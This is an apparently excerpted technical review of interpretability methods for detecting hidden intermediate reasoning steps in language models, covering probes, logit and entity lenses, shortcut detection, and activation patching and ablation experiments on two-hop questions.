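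This proves that such codes can exist, but it is weak evidence about large language models, because these networks were tiny, they were not transformers, and the larger ones did use separate linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate linear subspaces when they are large enough. The curved representations of line length in Claude are a different case, because a linear probe can read them.

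### The same entity in different formats

More recent work on transformers has found a subtler problem, in which each format is linear but the context determines which one the model uses. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, lists of eight characters whose descriptions implied traits such as "patient" or "brave" without naming them. They tried to read the traits from the activations at the full stops.

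The model represents a character's trait on the character's own tokens and again on the next character's tokens, but in nearly unrelated formats. If Alice is tall and Bob is cool, Bob's tokens carry both "the current character is cool" and "the previous character was tall". The probe weights for current and previous traits had a correlation of only 0.11. The two formats also differed in which traits had similar representations, so rotating one does not produce the other. A probe trained to find "tall" on Alice's tokens could easily miss it on Bob's.

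To find both, Bogdan and Lindsey built a probe out of several linear classifiers and a router that decides how much weight to give each one:

probe output = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + … + α_K W_K h)

Here h is the activation, each W is a classifier for one format, and the weights α depend on h and on which character the question is about. The probe used four classifiers because adding more improved accuracy little. Training did not specify which format belonged where, but the probe learned to use one classifier for the current character and another for the previous one, and it read the traits of both with high accuracy. Traits of characters further back were harder to read, except for those of the first character.

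Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the format of bridge entities directly in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and on two-hop questions made by joining some of those facts. Each question had three tokens, an entity followed by two relations. For the spider sentence, these would be "webs", "spun by" and "number of legs". Using the logit lens, they could read the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5, and the answer emerged at the second relation in the layers above.

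Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the model represents an entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. They took the layer-5 activation for the bridge entity from a different fact, put it into the two-hop question, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Early in training, the answer usually changed. Later it stayed the same more often, and this improvement coincided with better answers to two-hop questions the model had never seen. They conclude that the model gradually learned a common format for each entity.

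If so, a probe fitted to "spider" in one set of contexts could miss it in another when a model hasn't learned the relevant facts thoroughly. But memorisation could also explain the early failures. At an early checkpoint, the answer was already highly probable while the bridge entity had not clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Replacing the layer-5 activation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the activation mattered, but it could have acted as a cue for a memorised answer rather than as a bridge entity.

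Even in the finished model, the bridge entity was represented very differently when the model inferred it than when the prompt named it. The cosine similarity between the inferred entity's layer-5 activation and the layer-1 activation at the entity's own token was −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. An auditor who recorded the model's early activation for the word "spider" and searched for that pattern in later layers would have missed the entity, but the logit lens would have detected it because it compares activations with the directions the model uses for output.

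When Zhang and colleagues looped the model by making its top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, the similarity rose to 0.81. The looped model could also use a fact as the second hop when it had seen that fact only on its own in training. It answered 97% of such questions when the first hop had appeared in a two-hop training question and 84% when neither hop had. The ordinary model almost always failed on both kinds. If large looped models work similarly, searching for hidden steps with patterns taken from input words may work better on them than on ordinary models. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for a model trained on ordinary text.

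There is also evidence that formats are more stable than these results suggest. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) introduces an "Entity Lens", which uses a learned vector to make a model write out the entity that an activation represents. A vector trained on layer 20 of the open model Phi-2 still produced relevant names from other layers, and the paper concludes that entity representations do not depend on the layer. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the lens uses a language model to interpret the activations, which could recognise several formats. The test also used entities mentioned in the text, not ones the model had to infer. As with the other lenses, performance varied with the number of tokens in the name.

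### Information carried by attention

A decoder normally reads one activation at a time, but some information depends on how two activations fit together. In each attention head, a position sends out a query vector q, and every earlier position s offers a key vector k_s and a value vector v_s. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

weight on position s = softmax over s of (q · k_s)
output = sum over s of (weight on s × v_s)

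An attention head's keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what information it copies from them. Whether a query matches a key depends on the product of the two vectors, so a readout of only one may not reveal the match. For instance, if two positions each hold +1 or −1 at random, knowing one number doesn't help predict whether they match.

Bogdan and Lindsey showed how a model can use this to take a step without moving the intermediate information to the answer position. They gave Qwen3-32B a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked who came after Alice. The answer position appears to attend to tokens marked "the previous character was Alice", which are Bob's, and retrieve the name "Bob". Copying keys from a list with a different order changed the answer more than copying values did. The mark led the model to Bob through the keys, so a lens at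 the answer position might show only "Bob".

Models also have to track which facts belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used contexts like "a green square and a blue circle" and found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to each shape and its colour. A lens might show "green", "square", "blue" and "circle" but not which colour goes with which shape, because a binding ID is an abstract tag and not a word.

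Attention can also explain why a step appears at one position and not at another. Zhang and colleagues blocked the second relation from attending to the first, three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero, while blocking lower layers had almost no effect. The bridge entity therefore stays at the first relation until layer 6 or later, so a search at the second relation in earlier layers would miss it.

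DeepSeek V3 sends information through its filler in a similar way. Brauer and colleagues found that without filler, the answer position at layer 40 directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, while 13% went to the dots when there were ten and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots attended to the question and to one another. The researchers swapped filler between questions by copying the dots' keys and values. With 100 dots, a swap raised the other question's answer from about 96th place to about 11th, and the model output that answer 13% of the time.

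A model sometimes combines information only at the end of a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined texts in which several operations change the state of things. The models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating the current state from token to token or from layer to layer. If an auditor looked for the current state halfway through such a text, a null result would be correct, because the model has not yet worked it out.

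### What a stronger probe costs

A more powerful probe can deal with many of these problems by combining several directions, decoding an onion representation, choosing between formats or comparing two positions. But the probe may then compute the intermediate step "spider" itself, even if the model did not.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before the current generation, to identify the part of speech of each word. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word had a randomly chosen label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Ran" might always be 10 and "the" always 15. ELMo couldn't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them itself. The gap between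 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

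The large neural network gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labelling, so its high score is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it did not reliably help.

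Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Words are probably easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

To check a probe for hidden steps, an auditor could label each description of an animal with a randomly chosen animal and keep that label fixed. If the probe learns to match "the animal that spins webs" with "horse" almost as easily as with "spider", its success with the real labels is weak evidence of what the model computed. Testing the probe on descriptions outside its training set would also help, since memorised pairs are no use there.

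Control tasks test whether a probe could have memorised its way to a high score, but they don't rule out a probe that learns a general rule. Suppose an activation contains 74 and 6, and the auditor trains a probe to find their sum. The probe might learn to add from a modest number of examples but fail to memorise random labels, so it would look selective even though it did the addition itself. The auditor can check this by training the same probe on the lowest layer, before the model could have added anything. If the probe does just as well there, its success at higher layers is not evidence that the model computed the sum.

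Selectivity also can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. A copy of Alice's height is easy to decode from Bob's tokens, and Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B uses this copy to detect a clash between neighbouring characters. But when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the copy on Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, while changing Alice's own tokens did have an effect. A probe that finds "tall" on Bob's tokens is right about what the activation contains, but the model doesn't use that copy to answer this question.

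Different models may use such copies differently. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the sentence structure makes a model more likely to attach two relationships to the single word "food". When Bogdan and Lindsey asked about sentences like this, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance and several much larger open models often failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the newer models make more use of information about the previous entity or track both in some other way. A probe design that works on an open model could therefore miss a step in a frontier model that stores it differently.

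## Correct answers that never pass through the intermediate

A model can sometimes answer correctly without using the intermediate step. If it has memorised a direct link from "the animal that spins webs" to "8", a search that finds no "spider" is correct, and a better decoder would not change the result.

An auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct null result. The model may have both facts stored, be able to name the animal that spins webs when another question requires it, and combine the facts as soon as it writes out its reasoning. The model also did some relevant computation, because even a shortcut has to pick out the right words in the question and retrieve something from memory.

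### Ways to skip the step

Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often appear together in text. "United States" is also a good guess for any question that asks for a country. A model could answer correctly in either of these ways without working out the year.

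There are at least four kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | What the model has learned | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject | "Scarlett Johansson" goes with "United States" | The answer stays the same when the rest of the question is masked |
| From the pattern | "United States" often follows "the country of" | The answer stays the same when the name is masked |
| From the wording | This particular sentence has a familiar ending | The answer changes when synonyms replace some of the words |
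| Fused facts | A single lookup leads from the name and both relations to the answer | Masking doesn't reveal it |

Fused facts are the hardest to detect because the model needs the whole question to retrieve them, just as it does for two-step reasoning. If a model has stored "legs of the web-spinning animal: 8" as one entry, masking either "legs" or "webs" will make the model answer incorrectly. The only good way to rule out a fused fact is to know what was in the training data.

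### Questions without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to build a set of questions whose subject and answer had never appeared together in training. They started with pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and looked for pairs in which each fact was well known but few people would have reason to write about both ends of the chain. They left out several kinds of question:

- questions whose ends people often mention together, such as a novel and the creator of its main character
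- questions where another well-known fact gives the same answer, as Johansson's country of birth does
- questions where the subject's name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States

This left about 100,000 questions. The researchers then searched roughly 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names. Only 7,232 questions remained. The public corpora were a substitute, since most developers don't publish their training data. But the results on certain types of question were still strong when the researchers repeated the check with Google searches of the whole web.

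The last filter was different for each model. If a model answered a question correctly and still got it right with the subject's name removed, the researchers excluded that question as guessable. They also excluded responses that listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity first. For the remaining questions, they calculated:

latent composability = correct two-hop answers / questions where the model knows both single facts

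Without these precautions, the average score across models was about three times as high. The researchers also checked an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, and found that the subject and answer of 85% of its questions appeared together at least once in a single public corpus. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. Appearing together makes a shortcut possible, but a model doesn't necessarily learn a link between two things from every document that mentions both.

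### Countries and years

The results depend heavily on the type of bridge entity:

| Latent composability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall score is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country, so the high scores for countries come from a fairly small sample. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. It had the facts it needed and could combine them, but usually not without writing out the steps.

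Yang, Kassner and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often states facts about countries together. They also used Patchscopes on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to look for the bridge entity in questions where the model had learned both facts. They found countries more often than years. This fits the idea that the model often doesn't work out the year at all, although Patchscopes may also be worse at recognising years.

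These models date from 2024. Newer models correctly answer many of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, which also often have a number as the hidden step, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a current model needs a shortcut for such questions.

The open model OLMo 7B allows a stricter check because its developers released all its training data in order. The researchers tested 557 checkpoints saved during training. In 110 cases, the model knew both facts at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. In 13 of these, it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it learned the single facts first. The subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence, so even a small model can sometimes combine facts without having seen the two together.

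### Facts learned apart

Another way to control for shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts, which no earlier text contains. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes models trained on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 such chains, training included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the model how to combine facts. For the other 243, the model saw only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

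All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the 243 held-out chains was no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct city hardly more probability than a city taken from another question.

If an auditor finds no trace of "Hay" while one of these models tries to answer immediately, the model may still know who Russ married and be able to find out where she was born. One sentence of written reasoning is usually enough for it to name her and her birthplace.

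The researchers tried to fix the failure in two ways. They first considered where the model stores each fact, since the second lookup can only follow the first if the second fact is in a later layer. If facts were spread over the layers at random, they would be in the right order about half the time, so order alone would predict about 50% accuracy, much higher than the models achieved. To ensure the right order, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help.

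An extra training objective then rewarded the model for making the bridge entity readable. It applied the logit lens at layer 10, at the end of the bridge entity's description, and raised the score of the correct name. The model learned to make the entity readable almost perfectly on its training questions, but not on held-out ones. A decoder that works on questions a model has practised may therefore find nothing on new questions of the same form, and that null result could be correct.

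Other ways of presenting the facts were more successful:

| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | above chance |
| First invented, second real | about 20% correct |

The model may skip the hidden step in the second row. The researchers suggest that reading about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document teaches the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". If so, a search for "Hay" should find nothing. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from memory, which probably makes them easier to combine.

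The last row is the best evidence of two-step reasoning. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked two-hop questions about real properties of the language, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 65%, so it seems to have combined them in roughly three out of ten of those cases.

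No training text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, and the researchers call the result definitive. The argument may have a small gap in another of their examples, where Nadia was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so the model could have guessed some answers about her country from her name. Her surname would not have helped it guess her favourite programming language, though.

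It is still unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. The researchers suspect that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from the fact about Russ and to recognise "Hay" as an input from the fact about Hay's birthplace, and that the two representations don't match. The small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained had a similar mismatch between entities it inferred and entities it read. But this doesn't explain why the mismatch would matter less when the second fact is real, and the researchers say that result surprised them.

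### Telling a shortcut from reasoning

An auditor can't choose an ordinary model's training data, so they would like to recognise a shortcut from the activations. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for this in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* and tested it on LLaMA 2, Pythia and several small DeepSeek models.

They first sorted questions by the models' behaviour. A question went into the shortcut group if the model still answered correctly with part of the question masked, or if rewording the question changed the answer. For LLaMA 2 7B, this group had 1,878 questions, of which 1,018 had shortcuts from the subject, 728 from the pattern and 132 from the wording. A question went into the reasoning group if the model showed no sign of a shortcut, knew both single facts, and named the bridge entity when it reasoned in writing. Only 328 questions qualified.

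They then used attention knockout, which prevents one position from reading another. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject for several consecutive layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 40–50%. The drop occurred in both groups, but in somewhat earlier layers for shortcuts. The shortcut therefore involves retrieving information about the subject, even though it skips the bridge entity.

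The groups differed in what the subject's activation contained. The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens. For an entity such as Peru, they also collected the words in Wikipedia passages about it, without common words and fragments. The entity's attribute rate (AR) is the share of the decoded tokens that appear in this collection:

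AR(Peru) = decoded tokens found in passages about Peru / all decoded tokens

This is a looser test than searching for "Peru" itself, since any related word counts. In LLaMA 2 7B, the average rates at the layers that mattered most were:

| Attribute rate | Reasoning group | Shortcut group |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (Machu Picchu) | 53% | 48% |
| Bridge entity (Peru) | 58% | 5% |
| Answer (Spanish) | 38% | 35% |

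The entities in brackets illustrate the roles for a question about the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is. Only the rate for the bridge entity differs much between the groups. The Attribute Rate Ratio (ARR) compares it with the rate for the answer:

ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

A positive value indicates reasoning through the bridge entity, and zero or a negative value indicates a shortcut. With the averages above and natural logarithms, the ratio is log(58/38) ≈ 0.42 for the reasoning group and log(5/35) ≈ −1.95 for the shortcut group.

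Across all the models, the ratio correctly classified 86–89% of the reasoning questions and 89–92% of the shortcut questions. These figures overstate how well it would do on an arbitrary question. More than half of LLaMA 2 7B's two-hop questions belonged to neither group, and the ratio may be less reliable on those. Shortcuts were also much more common than reasoning among this model's labelled questions, so of the roughly 470 that the ratio would classify as reasoning, about 180 would actually be shortcuts. A "shortcut" classification would be right about 98% of the time, but only about 88% if the two groups were the same size.

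A more serious problem with using the ratio to check a null result is that it also depends on the logit lens. If a model represents Peru in a format the lens can't read, the bridge entity's attribute rate will be low and the ratio will probably indicate a shortcut. This may be why it misclassified some of the reasoning questions. An auditor who has already failed to find "Peru" with the lens therefore learns little from the ratio, which could fail for the same reason.

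Two further experiments suggest that the ratio is a meaningful measure. The researchers trained LLaMA 2 7B on text that put subjects and answers together, to encourage shortcuts. In the reasoning group, the attribute rate for the bridge entity fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate for the answer fell only from 38% to 37%. More training may therefore remove a hidden step that a decoder could previously find, even if the model's answers stay the same.

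They also added false first facts to the prompt, such as that William W. Blair was born in Beijing, and asked for the county of his birthplace. The false fact should change the answer less often when a model links Blair directly to the county than when it goes through his birthplace. Among the answers that stayed correct, 77% had a negative ratio in LLaMA 2 7B and 79% in the 13B model. Among those that became wrong, the figures were 54% and 42%. The difference is in the expected direction, but there are many exceptions.

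### Two routes at once

A model can use both a shortcut and the hidden step on the same prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers traced the computation using a replacement model, a more interpretable approximation of the original that breaks its activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. From this they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also influenced the answer directly, without going through the Texas features.

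The researchers then tested the graph on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". At the strength they used, changing the bridge entity outweighed whatever the direct link contributed.

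Lindsey and colleagues say, however, that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that two routes can operate at once, but not how often they do.

The attribute rates suggest that correct answers may often bypass the intermediate. In LLaMA 2 7B, words related to the answer were about as frequent in the subject's activation when the model seemed to reason (38%) as when it seemed to take a shortcut (35%). Some of these words may also relate to the bridge entity, but a direct association between subject and answer could easily be active in both cases.

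If a model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct link, failing to find Texas would still be a false negative, even though the direct link can make Texas look unnecessary. Suppose the Texas route adds 6 points to the score for "Austin", the direct route adds 5, and the best competing city has a score of 4. Removing either route leaves Austin in first place. Someone who removed one route at a time might conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would change the model's answer.

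### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model takes the steps one after another, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found many cases where the answer became readable first. They applied Patchscopes to two open models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists every intermediate entity. They analysed questions where the model answered correctly and also knew each individual fact.

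For each entity, they recorded the earliest layer at which Patchscopes produced its name. On the four-hop questions, the averages for Llama 3 8B were:

| Entity | Earliest layer at the subject's last token | Earliest layer at the question's last token |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Second bridge entity | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Third bridge entity | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Answer | 4.6 | 4.2 |

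At the last token of the question, the entities appeared in reverse order. The answer was readable there even before the first bridge entity was readable at the subject, where the chain would start if the model reasoned step by step.

Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions for Llama 3 8B, using only those where Patchscopes found both the first bridge entity and the answer. The answer came first in 37% of the two-hop questions, 46% of the three-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop questions. The last figure is based on 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%.

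The averages are less consistent across models. On GPT-J's four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, which is the normal order. In Llama 3 8B, the reversal became much smaller when the researchers kept only the Patchscopes outputs most similar to the question. With the stricter version of this filter applied to the whole dataset, the answer appeared at layer 5.8 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.9.

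Liu and colleagues explain the reversal with a form of shortcut. They think early layers recall many facts that the question suggests, including some from late in the chain, and that later layers select the answer from what has accumulated. They describe the early recall as similar to intuition. In their account, the probability of the right answer is approximately a sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(direct recall succeeds) + other routes

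This could explain why reversals become more common in longer chains. Suppose a model takes the step-by-step route 70% of the time, with each hop succeeding 80% of the time, and takes the direct route the other 30%, succeeding half the time. The direct route then accounts for about 25% of correct answers with two hops and about 34% with four, because the step-by-step route has more chances to fail. The example assumes that direct recall works equally well for long and short chains, which may overstate its success on long ones.

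Alternatively, the bridge entity may have been there first and Patchscopes detected it late, in which case the reversed order would be a product of the decoding method. A model may represent an inferred entity in a format that can't be decoded with the second prompt until later layers. The bridge entity may also form at a position between the subject and the end of the question, and the main comparison covered only those two places.

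Chance could also produce early answers. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and often includes common names such as countries and cities. If Patchscopes inserts an activation into each of 32 layers and repeats this three times, it makes 96 attempts to name the entity. If the attempts were independent, an irrelevant word with a 1% chance of turning up in each attempt would have about a 62% chance of appearing at least once, while a word with a 0.01% chance per attempt would have about a 1% chance. A common answer could therefore seem to appear before an obscure bridge entity even if the activation contained neither.

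Liu and colleagues tested whether the early activations affect the answer by replacing them with activations from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens of the question had a larger effect than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses some early information near the end of the question. Llama 3 8B, which has the clearest reversal, seems to depend much less on that information, so in many of its reversed cases the early answer may be an association that contributes little to the final answer.

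Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- **Search for the wrong answer.** Look for the answer to another question of the same type, such as a different country. If it appears about as early as the right one, the early readings are mostly noise.
- **Use the same entity in both roles.** Find questions where France is the bridge entity and others where it is the answer. If Patchscopes still reads France later as a bridge entity, the cause isn't that its name is rarer or harder to decode.
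- **Mask the subject.** If the right answer still appears early, the model is probably guessing it from the pattern of the question.
- **Invent the first fact.** Teach the model that Nadia's favourite language is Scala, then ask who created it. The model can't have memorised a link from Nadia to the creator, so if the creator's name still appears before "Scala" and chance doesn't explain it, Patchscopes is probably detecting "Scala" late.

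Until someone runs such tests, finding the answer in an early layer is weak evidence of a shortcut. An auditor who assumes the bridge entity must come first and stops searching at the layer where the answer appears could miss it if it becomes readable in a later layer. Even an ideal decoder would show only when each entity became readable, not whether the answer depends on it.

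## Testing for an intermediate step without decoding it

Activation patching can reveal a hidden step without translating anything into words. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the activation in the matching place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the answer changes, the saved activation contains something that affects the answer, whatever its format.

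*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a one-step example. The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the patched model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied part of the model probably helps it recall where landmarks are. Testing for an unwritten step between question and answer requires a more carefully chosen donor.

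### Putting a bee into the spider question

Take "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as the target and "The number of wings on the insect that makes honey is" as the donor. The donor's bridge entity is a bee and its answer is "4". Both sentences have eleven words and line up word for word, so a researcher can copy the activation at the donor's "is" into the target's "is" at any layer. The output suggests what the activation carried:

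| Output | What the patch probably carried |
|---|---|
| 6 | the bee, whose legs the model then counted |
| 4 | the donor's answer, or the bee along with the question about wings |
| 0 | the question about wings without the bee, since spiders have no wings |
| 8 | nothing decisive |

The most informative output is 6, because it answers neither prompt. The model can reach it by combining the donor's bee with the target's question about legs. The test doesn't require finding a "bee" direction, so it could work even if the model represents the bee as a curve or spreads it over many directions.

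A donor prompt with the same question would be much less useful. The answer to "The number of legs on the insect that makes honey is" is 6. If the patched model produced "6", we couldn't tell whether the activation represented the intermediate step, "bee", or the final answer.

If the model takes its steps in order, patching at "is" should give 8 in the early layers, 6 in some middle layers and 4 in the late layers. The 6 appears only if information about the bee reaches "is" before the information that the question is about wings. If both arrive at the same layer, the output changes directly from 8 to 4, and the researcher sees no clear sign of the bee even though the model used it.

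The patched model could also output 6 without using the intermediate step. All insects have six legs, so the patch would only need to carry over "insect", which is in the donor's text. A model disrupted by the patch might also guess 6 because it is a common number of legs. Prompts about countries avoid both problems. If the target is "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" and the donor is "The currency of the country where pizza originated is", the output "Rome" would be hard to explain without Italy as an intermediate step.

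The choice of position also matters because, in an early layer, the activation at "honey" still mostly represents the word "honey". Copying it to "webs" is like changing the prompt to ask about the animal that spins honey, and the model could work out the bee in later layers. An output of 6 would then show that the model uses the clue, not that the copied activation already represented the bee. Running the model on a prompt with "honey" typed in place of "webs" would show how much of the effect comes from the clue alone.

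The researcher can run this test without a decoder but still needs a hypothesis. To choose the donor and interpret a result of 6, the researcher has to suspect that the model's intermediate step is an animal.

### Transplanting the dots

Brauer and colleagues used a form of patching on DeepSeek V3, transplanting its filler dots from one question to another. This raised the donor question's answer from about 96th place to about 11th. They tested 500 pairs of one-fact addition questions with different facts but the same number to add. The model output the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

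The systems of equations gave a similar result. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from about 236th place to about 15th. The transplant changed the model's output 35% of the time, but only 6% of outputs were the donor's answer. This suggests that the transplant usually disrupted the target's calculation without fully replacing it.

On two-fact addition, the researchers kept one element the same in both questions and varied the other. The prompt with 50 dots had 53 filler positions. The results when they varied the first element were:

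| Positions copied | Rise in the donor's answer | Model outputs the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places, from 88th to 18th | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |

The 12 positions recovered 93% of the shift. For the second element, 16 positions recovered 85%. The model seems to depend on particular dots for particular facts.

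Copying all the dots requires no decoder, so this part of the experiment would have worked even if every lens had returned noise. But the researchers needed a decoder to choose the 12 positions, and used the logit lens to find ones where the right number ranked first among numbers in more than 15% of correctly answered questions.

These experiments have the same-question problem. Suppose the donor asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 35 + 93 = 128, and the target asks for somebody else's age plus 93. The patched model should move towards 128 whether the dots carried the age or the finished sum. A donor asking for Mozart's age plus 50 would distinguish the two, because the patched model should then move towards 128 if the dots carried the age and towards 85 if they carried the sum. The logit lens suggests that most dots hold facts and that the sum forms just before the answer,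 but that evidence comes from a decoder. The transplants alone show only that the dots carry something specific to the question that affects the answer.

### Swapping the bridge entity

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a narrower intervention, which changes only two word directions. To turn a spider into an ant, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens directions side by side in a matrix V, and calculate how much of each is in the activation h:

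c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the combination of the two directions closest to h. They then exchange the two amounts, an operation written σ, and put the result back:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If h contained 0.8 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", it now contains 0.1 of "spider" and 0.8 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

One experiment tested this on 50 two-hop questions by replacing each bridge entity with a random one from the same category at every position. The model's top answer changed to the correct one for the new entity in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

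Because the question about legs stays the same, this design again risks confusing the bridge entity with the answer. The "spider" direction might overlap with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", so the swap could change the answer without changing the animal. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' own directions and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. If it had worked by directly inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The timing comparison therefore serves the same purpose as the question about wings in the bee design.

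The same kind of swap works on steps that aren't entities. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the ending to "morning light". The model chose "morning" before the rhyme, so the plan must have affected the words leading up to it. In another test, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the directions related to repeating and switching reversed its choice in both cases.

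These swaps depend on the J-lens for both directions, and in the worked examples the researchers first confirmed that the hidden word was readable with it. A swap can therefore show that the model uses a step the lens has found, but it helps little when the lens has found nothing, because there may be too little along either word's direction to exchange.

### Removing whatever is in the J-space

An ablation, which deletes part of an activation, can test for a word-like intermediate step without identifying it. At each position across a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the activation's component along each. They left out directions for words among the unmodified model's top ten predictions, to avoid deleting the answer itself. On the spider question, this would remove "spider" but keep "8".

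The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 answered almost all the two-hop questions correctly. Ablation over the widest band of layers reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Scores on several other tasks stayed at or near their normal level:

| Hardly affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice knowledge questions | two-hop questions |
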